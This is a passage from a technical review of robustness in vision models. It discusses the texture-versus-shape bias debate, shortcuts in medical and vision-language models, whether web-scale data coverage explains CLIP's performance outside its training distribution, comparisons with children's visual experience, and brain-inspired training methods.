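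Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised several objections to the design. The texture images also contained colour and bits of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which increased the amount of texture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. And when two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one, even if it relies on the other in normal pictures.

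They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs of everyday objects. Twenty people viewed the photographs with the usual brief display and mask, but the list of names they chose from also included "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their normal accuracy that people and three models kept. The second ResNet-50 has the same design as the first but was trained with a more modern procedure.

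| Manipulation | People | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, modern | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape: 9 pieces, shuffled | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape: 36 pieces, shuffled | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture: smoothed surfaces | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour: greyscale | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Each piece keeps its texture, so a network that relied mostly on texture should have stayed fairly accurate. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and have no built-in preference for texture.

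The first half of that conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the manipulations were not equally strong. By the team's measurements, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' accuracy much more. Comparing people and networks on the same manipulation avoids this problem and partly supports the older claim, since under smoothing people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%.

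Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both experiments. Many of the original conflict images are hard to recognise. People asked to name the textures agreed little with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When ImageNet networks could choose from all 1,000 categories, they named the texture in 21% of the images and the shape in 4%, so the famous percentages describe a minority of their answers. The ratio of shape to texture answers can also hide how well a model uses either cue. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

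Kim and colleagues made a new set of images that show either shape or texture alone, and scored models by how high the right label ranked among all their answers. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's score, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The new figure also depends on the team's choice of ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and might have been higher or lower with different ones.

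The narrower claim that remains is that one generation of models, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training, depends more than people do on small local details, including texture and the contours of parts. Better training removes much of this difference without changing the networks' design. Dependence on texture also varies with the subject matter. It was heavy in Burgert and colleagues' tests of networks trained on satellite images, which makes sense when the task is to tell fields from housing.

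### Shortcuts in vision-language models

CLIP comes close to the human figures in all four rows of the table. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in several versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart to CLIP, and also in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training makes smaller networks rely less on texture and more on shape. On this point, models that learn from images and text have become much more like people.

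Vision-language models have other shortcuts, however. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. When word and ink disagreed, CLIP and the other models were considerably more likely to answer with the word, and inside CLIP the word's shape was easier to separate out than the colour. Some vision-language models also answer from memory when shown altered versions of familiar objects.

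*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a model had to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like the ink around a mole, wires show that a doctor already suspected an illness. A model that relies on them will seem most accurate on patients whose condition somebody has already noticed, so it is much less useful as a second opinion than its accuracy suggests.

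### Models that read the hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and the look of a slide depends partly on the laboratory's staining procedure. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks trained on such slides and used as a basis for specific diagnostic tools. All ten strongly represented the medical centre a slide came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), for nine of the ten, the centre could be predicted from the network's output with 93% to 99% accuracy, which was higher than the accuracy for cancer type.

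The hospital a slide came from influenced the diagnostic tools and led to errors. When a classifier got a cancer type wrong, it was typically because the slide resembled slides of other cancers from the same centre, so the classifier was in effect matching the laboratory instead of the tumour.

Networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays have a similar problem. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that these networks were accurate on X-rays from the sources in their training data but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources. They attribute this to cues such as differences between X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned.

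The signal that identifies the hospital is difficult to remove from the data. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes an analysis of 20 pathology networks in which researchers standardised the stain colours and corrected the networks' outputs for differences between centres. The two steps together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy from one centre to another. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, trained a small add-on to remove the hospital signal and largely kept the accuracy on disease. However, the evidence that the signal shrank comes from plots of the network's outputs. Better accuracy at a new hospital would be more convincing.

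### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to rebalance the data. In the cow and camel set, counting each of the 50 exceptions 19 times would make the background useless as a cue. But somebody must first know that the background is the problem and label it in every picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such labels are rarely available, and that a network can easily overfit a handful of exceptions. Even with the extra weight on the 50 pictures, the network might just memorise them.

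Collecting data from more machines doesn't always help. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* points out that if most of the sick patients are still scanned on one machine, the machine still predicts the disease. Even data from a single machine can mislead a network, because the machine's sensors age and its software changes. If a study enrols sick patients first and healthy ones later, those changes will correlate with the diagnosis.

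Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed what the network has to learn. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), that is, what images with a given label look like, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

For images, the team used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the software adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once assuming the label "cow" and once assuming "camel", and picks the label with the smaller error. Grass alone is not enough for this task, because the model also has to reconstruct the animal. In a text experiment, an ordinary classifier's training signal soon faded on examples that fitted the shortcut, as in the calculation above, but the generative classifier's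 did not.

The table gives percentage accuracy on five benchmarks. "Familiar" means data like the training data. "Shifted" means data from a new source or the group of examples on which the classifier does worst.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, familiar | Generative, familiar | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
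| CelebA (hair colour, few blond men) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did better on all five shifts without being told what the shortcut was. The Camelyon result is encouraging because it involves a new hospital, where the pathology networks had trouble. Some of the gains are less impressive next to stronger competitors. On CelebA, a method that only balances the classes reached 68.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points on familiar data, which many users would not accept. The team trained every model from scratch, so the results don't show how the method compares with large pretrained networks.

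The diffusion model also has to process each image several times for every possible label, which Li, Kumar and Pathak say takes too much computation to be practical at present. The generative approach isn't better on all data, either. In a simple simulation, it relied very little on the misleading cue as long as the real one was very consistent. When the team made the real cue four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data.

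## Whether more training data teaches generalisation or only covers more cases

Most of the models that caught up with people on distorted images were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. One explanation is that a larger and more varied collection teaches a network general features, which also work in contexts absent from its training data. The other is that the web already contains blurred, noisy and hand-drawn pictures, so the older tests are no longer out of distribution for a model trained on it. If web-scale models learned general features, they should also generalise to contexts missing from the web, but if they only trained on more kinds of picture, they should do about as badly there as a network trained on ImageNet.

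Li and colleagues' search of LAION makes coverage a possible explanation for how models handle blur, noise and compression, but it doesn't prove that a model needs to train on pictures with these distortions. A more direct test is to remove the training pictures that resemble the test pictures, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy remains.

### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this with CLIP. The two most important of their six tests were ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

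At first, CLIP's accuracy on sketches seemed likely to come from similar images in its training data, LAION. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches that resembled nothing in LAION and up to 69% on those with a near-duplicate there.

To measure resemblance, the team used a separate CLIP model that turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For every test image t, the team found the most similar picture z in ImageNet and then deleted from the web collection every picture x that was more similar still:

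delete x if s(t, x) > s(t, z)

After these deletions, the web collection contained no pictures closer to the test pictures than those in ImageNet. The deletions removed only 8.3 million pictures for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R, out of about 201 million (LAION without its duplicates, plus ImageNet). The team then trained CLIP from scratch on each reduced collection.

When the closest matches to the test images were removed from its training data, CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on the sketches and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R. An ImageNet network that did as well as CLIP on ordinary photographs would get only about 14% of the sketches right, so removing the matches reduced CLIP's 36-point lead on the sketches by about 5 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches are one cause of CLIP's performance but not the main one.

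However, they acknowledged a gap in the deletion. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the rule deletes very similar sketches of dogs but leaves most sketches of teapots and cats, so the retrained CLIP was still trained on millions of drawings.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, largely the same group closed this gap with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural (mostly photographs), renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION and perhaps 14%, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the reduced collection from 2023.

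The team then trained CLIP only on the images that a strict classifier labelled natural, about 57 million. For comparison, they trained it on an equally large random sample of LAION and on a mixture in which renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images. They also removed misplaced images from the tests, since some collections meant to contain only photographs or only drawings contained both. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

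| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in its training set, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. It did slightly better on natural images than the model trained on a random sample, so the filtered training set wasn't worse overall. Even the remaining 17.8% accuracy may partly reflect coverage, because the classifier used for filtering was set to be right about 98% of the time, which could have left up to about a million non-natural images among the 57 million.

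The result also held at different dataset sizes. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the one trained on a random sample, whether both training sets held 4 million images or 57 million. If more data alone taught general features, this ratio should have risen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, which is plausible, but the largest size they tested was little more than ten times the smallest, and some modern training sets hold billions of images.

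Models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions, such as drawings, to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

These experiments are strong evidence for coverage, but only when it comes to style. Neither removed blurred or noisy pictures, so they don't measure how much coverage contributed to the results on distorted photographs.

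### Recombining familiar parts

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible if CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but not close matches for each test drawing. It could then recognise a drawn dog partly from photographs of dogs and partly from drawings of other things. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, which means handling a new combination of familiar parts. It involves both coverage and generalisation, because the training data cover the parts but not the combination.

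Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched for test images showing objects that never appeared together in CLIP's training data. They accurately predicted CLIP's performance on these images from how often each object had appeared on its own. They conclude that CLIP learns to separate objects and recombine them, and that a better balance between common and rare objects would help even without more data.

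Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations that a model saw in training. Variety improved performance on new combinations, and quantity alone did not. Models that saw enough combinations came to represent an image as a sum, with one part for each concept:

f(red, square) = f(red) + f(square)

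Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from few combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, for instance, 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to work out the other 81 if the parts add up. CLIP and DINO (a family of models that learn from images without labels) did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they only partly have this structure.

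Recombination can also fail badly. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which styles and object classes appeared in the training data. CLIP needed varied styles in training to handle either a new style or a new pairing of style and class. In some set-ups it did worse on new pairings than on a style absent from training, so partial coverage of a context does not guarantee even partial success.

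### Distortions meant to be absent from the web

LAION-C addresses the dispute with distortions that the training data should not contain, rather than by removing pictures from that data. Li and colleagues designed the distortions and then checked in three ways how new they are.

One of these checks, the search that found blur and noise in LAION, shows that ImageNet-C is not new to web-scale models, but it doesn't show that the six replacements are new. The next check used difficulty as a stand-in for novelty. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, the average model's accuracy stayed close to or above 60%, and the better models' scores bunched together. On LAION-C, accuracy was lower and varied much more. This is weak evidence of novelty, because an image can be hard for other reasons. The strongest Stickers condition hides almost all of the object, so it would be hard however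 many such pictures a model had seen.

The remaining check uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers developed to judge how closely computer-generated pictures resemble real ones. A network first turns every image in two collections into a list of features. For each collection, the method then calculates the average of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The distance is

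FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1 in one collection, and 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in the other, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Two collections with the same averages and covariances have a distance of 0.

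Li and colleagues used features from a CLIP model to measure a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore further from typical web images, but part of that distance may not come from distortion, because LAION-C covers 16 kinds of object and would differ from typical web images even if its images were undistorted.

FID also compares whole collections, so it can miss the individual pictures that determine coverage. If one LAION image in a thousand were a photo mosaic, LAION's averages would hardly change, but a training set of 400 million images would include 400,000 mosaics. This is plausible, since photo mosaics and "glitch" effects are both popular online. A better check would be to look for the closest matches to each test image, as in the 2023 experiment with CLIP.

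If LAION-C's distortions are rare in web-scale training data, the scores on this benchmark are evidence that training on such data did more than cover additional cases. EVA-02 scored more than three times as high as the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, although the two models also differ in size and design.

### What extra training on LAION-C shows

Li and colleagues took a vision transformer that had been trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet, and trained it further on 336,000 distorted images. The table shows its accuracy in percent before and after this extra training.

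| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Only the starting figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers differ from the team's results broken down by intensity, so the size of those two gains is uncertain. The scores after training are still high enough to show that LAION-C is not an impossible test.

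The gains are also some indirect evidence that LAION-C's distortions are rare in LAION. If LAION already contained many mosaics, training on another few hundred thousand images should not have raised accuracy on Mosaic by 35 points. The argument is loose, because the extra training also taught the model the exact settings of each distortion and focused it on the 16 categories.

The extra training made the six distortions part of the model's training distribution, so its new scores measure coverage and don't show that it became better at handling unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues think the model probably relied on "spurious" features that people would not use, and they advise against this kind of training as a way to make models more robust. The 2018 results also give little reason to expect such training to help with a seventh distortion, since networks trained on eight distortions remained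 close to guessing on a ninth.

### How accuracy grows with scale

Accuracy on out-of-distribution tests generally rises with the amount of training data. Most of these results don't show whether the models learned to generalise better or just saw more cases like those in the test, because a larger web collection usually adds both more variety and more coverage of such cases.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a log-linear relationship between how often a concept appears in the training data and how well a model handles it, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds ten points, adding another ten requires 10,000 pictures in total. The pattern held after controlling for similarity between training and test images. For individual concepts, this fits the explanation that more data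 only covers more cases, but the results of Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that models need much less additional data to handle combinations of well-covered concepts.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a similar curve for a neighbouring measure, the percentage of attempts to mislead a model with altered images that succeed:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

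By this formula, going from ImageNet's 1.3 million images to 400 million, about 300 times as many, lowers the rate only from about 36% to 28%. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.59) and the formula does not separate the two effects. Most CLIP models were easier to mislead than expected for the size of their training sets. The most resistant models were mainly versions of DINOv2, which learns without captions.

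Yet models that learn from captions score higher on OOD accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared models trained on large datasets and found that 14 of the 15 best were vision-language models, among which it counts CLIP and its relatives. The best of them reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model. The paper attributes this lead partly to language. But captioned web collections may also contain more drawings and other unusual images than the collections used for self-supervised models, and this wider coverage would produce the same ranking. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite earlier work by Fang and others in which language supervision made little difference and the choice of images made a large one.

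A fairer comparison trains both models on the same images. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) trained two families of models, openCLIP and openMaMMUT, on the same 1.4 billion captioned images. With enough computation, openMaMMUT did better on the average of five OOD tests, including sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. Coverage can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. However, openMaMMUT also overtook openCLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it may just be a better classifier overall.

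The best evidence on the dispute therefore comes from controlled experiments. CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training data and the number of images was kept the same, so coverage probably accounts for most of the progress on drawings. More varied data still improved performance on new combinations when the amount of data was controlled, so a well-chosen collection can teach a model to handle combinations it doesn't contain. LAION-C suggests that some of this generalisation extends to artificial distortions, but nobody has shown that its distortions are absent from the training data, whereas the 2024 experiment removed renditions.

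### How much children need to see

People are a useful comparison because they have seen far fewer images than the largest models are trained on. If robust recognition required a huge number of examples, young children should do badly on distorted pictures and improve steadily with age.

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Two of their three experiments followed the usual laboratory procedure with salt-and-pepper noise or eidolon distortions, but showed each picture for 300 milliseconds instead of 200. The children played a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide in training, and the experimenter explained the noise by saying somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures.

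Even the 4- to 6-year-olds beat the ImageNet-trained networks on distorted images. They were less accurate than adults overall, mainly because they did not yet know some of the categories well. For example, they recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. As the noise increased, they lost about the same share of their original accuracy as adults did, and robustness improved little after the age of nine. Visual experience keeps growing long after that, so its accumulation alone is a poor explanation for people's robustness. It could still matter before the age of four, which the study did not cover.

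The next table compares how many images people and networks learn from, in millions. For people, the low estimate of different images assumes one a minute, and the high estimate assumes one about every eight seconds. The low estimate of total views assumes one a second, and the high estimate assumes one per fixation.

| Learner | Different images | All views, including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Child of about 5 | 4.2–10.6 | 85–254 |
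| Adolescent of about 14 | 13.0–32.4 | 259–779 |
| ResNeXt (ImageNet) | 1.28 | 115 |
| BiT-M | 14 | 420 |
| SWSL | 940 | 978 |
| SWAG | 3,600 | 7,200 |

SWAG, a convolutional network trained on 3.6 billion images, averaged 64.2% accuracy on moderately and heavily distorted pictures, close to the 65.9% of 13- to 15-year-olds. It needed about nine times as many views as they did, even if each of their fixations counts as a view. BiT-M is a partial exception. It was about as robust as a 6- or 7-year-old after training on 14 million different images, which is within the range for a child of that age, but it saw each image 30 times.

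The test favoured people in one respect, because Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This selection may have narrowed or reversed some differences in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why robustness changed so little with age. The children also seem to have become robust in a different way from the networks. When shape and texture conflicted, 4- to 6-year-olds chose shape in 88% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 57% for BiT-M and 56% for SWSL.

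Other researchers have trained networks on recordings of what children see, rather than estimating it. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) used video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The 472 hours of recordings yield 9 million frames but cover only about 40 days of waking life. The networks learned from the frames without labels. The researchers then tested them on nine tasks, mostly by training a single additional layer with labelled examples.

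Averaged over nine tasks, networks trained on one child's video reached 65% to 70% of the performance of a network trained on all of ImageNet, about the same as one trained on a tenth of ImageNet. An untrained network reached 19%. These results show that a child's view contains enough to learn useful features, but they are weak evidence about robustness because only one of the tasks used distorted or restyled images. The networks trained on the child's video were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet network, possibly because a child sees the same objects in the same few rooms.

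Nobody knows how far such a network would get with a childhood's worth of video. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, extrapolated that networks would need between a million and a billion years of it to match people on ImageNet, and even longer on tests of robustness. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) increased model size and image resolution as well as the amount of data, and estimated 20,000 hours. That is less than the roughly 27,600 hours a five-year-old has been awake, by Huber and colleagues' figures. But the new estimate concerns ordinary photographs, and it extrapolates from experiments with at most 5,000 hours. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred thousand, which is too much for them to show whether networks can learn as efficiently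 as children.

More recordings would help, but there are still too few. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), the largest collection of natural video from young children's head cameras, BabyView, has 863 hours from 31 children, about 3% of the time one five-year-old has been awake. Orhan and Lake point out that video also leaves out much of what children learn from, since they hear and touch things as well as see them, and choose what to look at. Huber and colleagues add that people may get more out of limited experience by recombining memories in imagination and dreams, or may start with better inductive biases, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

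## Whether networks need the built-in assumptions of brains

Huber and colleagues could not rule out that children become robust on so few images because they start with better inductive biases. Several neuroscientists had already argued in 2019 that these biases separate brains from networks, and that engineers should borrow some of them. Researchers have since tried this in several ways, and the networks usually became more robust. However, it is often unclear how much the biology contributed, and the models that matched people on distorted images did so without borrowing from the brain.

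### The argument from inductive bias

*Engineering a less artificial intelligence*, by Fabian Sinz and four colleagues, starts from the point that many rules fit the same training data, and a learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. So if two learners have identical data and one generalises better, the cause must be a difference between the learners, such as their architecture or learning rule.

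Sinz and colleagues then made the empirical claim that networks have rather unspecific biases, so they often pick up patterns that hold only in the training data. They inferred that brains must have better biases, because brains constantly cope with much larger changes in sensory input. They argued that neuroscientists, who can study brains directly, should be able to supply constraints that improve the biases of networks. They did not expect larger or deeper networks to be enough.

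Researchers have proposed three ways to constrain what a network learns. An engineer could train one network on many tasks, since a shortcut that works for one task is unlikely to work for all of them. The engineer could also use recordings from animals to make a network represent images as real neurons do, or copy parts of the brain's structure.

Even if brains cope better with new contexts, it doesn't follow that they have better built-in biases, because brains and networks have never learned from the same data. A child gets years of continuous, moving, noisy experience, while an ImageNet network gets a million unrelated photographs. Orhan and Lake's networks, trained on video from children's head cameras, are the nearest thing to a fair comparison, but they had far less to learn from than a child does. A bias also helps only with certain kinds of data. A brain's biases presumably suit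 the surroundings in which animals evolved, but they may not suit mammograms.

### What evolution may already have learned

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes rather than to clever learning, which is a reason to expect a brain to have good biases before it has any experience. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig quite different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its own species digs.

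Children learn far more than mice, but little of that learning comes from labelled examples. Zador mentions a network trained on more than ten million of them. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to hear that many answers. Zador thinks inborn structure and learning work together. For instance, monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but must still learn to tell individuals apart.

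The genes cannot contain a complete plan of the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, and it takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, to say which neuron a connection leads to. The full plan would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each carrying two bits, so it is too small by a factor of roughly 600,000 to specify every connection in the brain. Genes must instead encode wiring rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", that apply repeatedly as the brain grows. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because a short rule cannot include the details of particular cases and so is more likely to work in general. He gives the example of the brain areas that process sight and sound, which have similar wiring.

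The genomic bottleneck is less tight than the comparison with a whole brain suggests. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which take up 8 × 10⁸ bits at 32 bits each, so a genome could store several such networks if it didn't also have to specify the rest of the body. By Zador's arithmetic, the genome is too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain, but it could still hold a lot of detail about what the world looks like.

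His argument also changes how to count training data. If evolution has already extracted regularities from the lives of countless ancestors, then training a network has to replace both evolution and childhood. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning". On this view, needing many more images than a child does doesn't mean that a network learns badly. It may need web-scale training to acquire biases that a baby inherits.

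Zador concludes that engineers should look for the brain's wiring rules. His best example is the convolutional network, whose design drew on the visual cortex. *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence* (Ullman, 2019) also recommends combining deep learning with innate structures like the brain's. A later article in The Transmitter proposes turning the genomic bottleneck into an algorithm so that networks need less data. But most of Zador's examples concern actions such as walking and digging, so they don't show that people inherit the ability to recognise a chair through heavy noise.

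### Fitting networks to recordings from animals

All five people who wrote the 2019 paper also took part in an early experiment with neural recordings, described in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019). Mice viewed 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. They could run on a treadmill while a microscope recorded about 8,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

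For every pair of photographs, the team calculated how similar the neurons' responses were. They then trained a network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and added a second term to its loss:

L = L_task + α · L_similarity

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

S_mouse is the similarity of two photographs in the mouse's neurons, S_network is their similarity in the network's intermediate layers, and α sets the weight of the second term. If the similarity is 0.5 for the mouse and 0.2 for the network, the penalty is about 0.12. Adding such a penalty is called regularising the network.

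The regularised network classified about 50% of the pictures correctly under the strongest noise, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty. It was only slightly less accurate than that network on clean pictures.

To test whether the mouse data mattered, the team repeated the training with the similarities shuffled at random, and with similarities taken from another network, VGG-19. Both versions improved tolerance of noise, though less than the mouse data did. The evidence for the mouse data is weaker for adversarial attacks. The median change needed to fool the network, measured by the largest change to any pixel, was 0.0025 without a penalty, 0.0030 with shuffled data and 0.0034 with mouse data. Shuffled data therefore produced more than half of the gain, even though shuffling had removed their connection to the pictures. Adversarial training raised the figure to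 0.029, but it takes a lot of computation and, as Li, Brendel and colleagues note, helps much less against kinds of attack that it doesn't include.

The recordings themselves did not produce the same benefit, which complicates the biological reading. The constraint that worked was an estimate of the mouse's neural responses, made by a small network that the team had trained to predict them. The team attributes the difference to the variability of real neurons, which respond differently each time the same picture appears. That is plausible, since a predictor averages out much of the variation. But the team doesn't know which aspect of the responses produced the benefit.

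Experiments with recordings from monkeys' brains have not settled whether networks need the built-in assumptions of brains. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), networks that learned both to classify images and to predict responses in the primary visual cortex (V1) became more robust to distortions absent from their training. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) found that shuffled recordings improved accuracy about as much as real ones (the difference was within 0.4%), but real ones gave better protection against adversarial attacks. Amii, a Canadian research institute, describes work in which random numbers with the same statistical properties as monkey recordings also improved object recognition.

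Some of the benefit, then, does not depend on what the neurons were responding to, because almost any extra constraint on a network's inner layers can keep it from fitting its training set too closely. Beyond this, the real recordings seem to help most clearly with resistance to noise and attacks. The 2022 experiment recorded only about a hundred neurons per monkey, and the monkeys were anaesthetised while being shown pictures such as European landmarks, so weak results are little evidence of what better data could achieve.

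### Copying the first stage of vision

Engineers can also build a model of V1 directly into a network. In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues placed a fixed model of V1 in front of ordinary networks. Its filters respond to edges of various sizes and orientations, as cells in V1 do, with random variation added to imitate real neurons. The combined networks were more robust to adversarial attacks and common distortions, taken together, than the same networks without the front end.

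*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* notes that this work also found a correlation between how closely a network's representations resemble the brain's and how robust the network is. That correlation could have other causes, such as differences in how the networks were trained. Any benefit from the front end's random variation is also weak support for copying V1, because engineers have long added such variation to networks to make them tolerate noise, without any reference to the brain.

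### Training that imitates an infant's sight

A newborn sees a blurred world with little contrast and almost no colour, which may be an advantage. Some children born with cataracts have lasting trouble recognising configurations even after surgeons remove the cataracts, possibly because the children missed part of the usual slow development of vision.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned published measurements of human sight, from birth to the age of 25, into a training schedule. Each training picture passes through three filters set to the network's simulated age. One blurs the picture. Another deletes the weakest components of its frequency spectrum, which imitates low sensitivity to contrast. The third mixes a grey version with the colour version:

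I_t = (1 − S_t) · I_grey + S_t · I_colour

where S_t rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. In the main version of the schedule, one pass through the training set stands for two months of life, so 25 years take 150 passes. The test pictures don't go through these filters, whatever the network's simulated age.

The team trained ResNet-50 in this way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the version that favoured shape most reached 0.90, within the human range. The balanced schedule also increased shape bias in all eight other architectures the team tried.

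Earlier work of this kind had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues trained separate networks with only some of the filters, and blur turned out to matter much less than contrast:

| Aspects of infant sight in the training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity (blur) | 0.41 |
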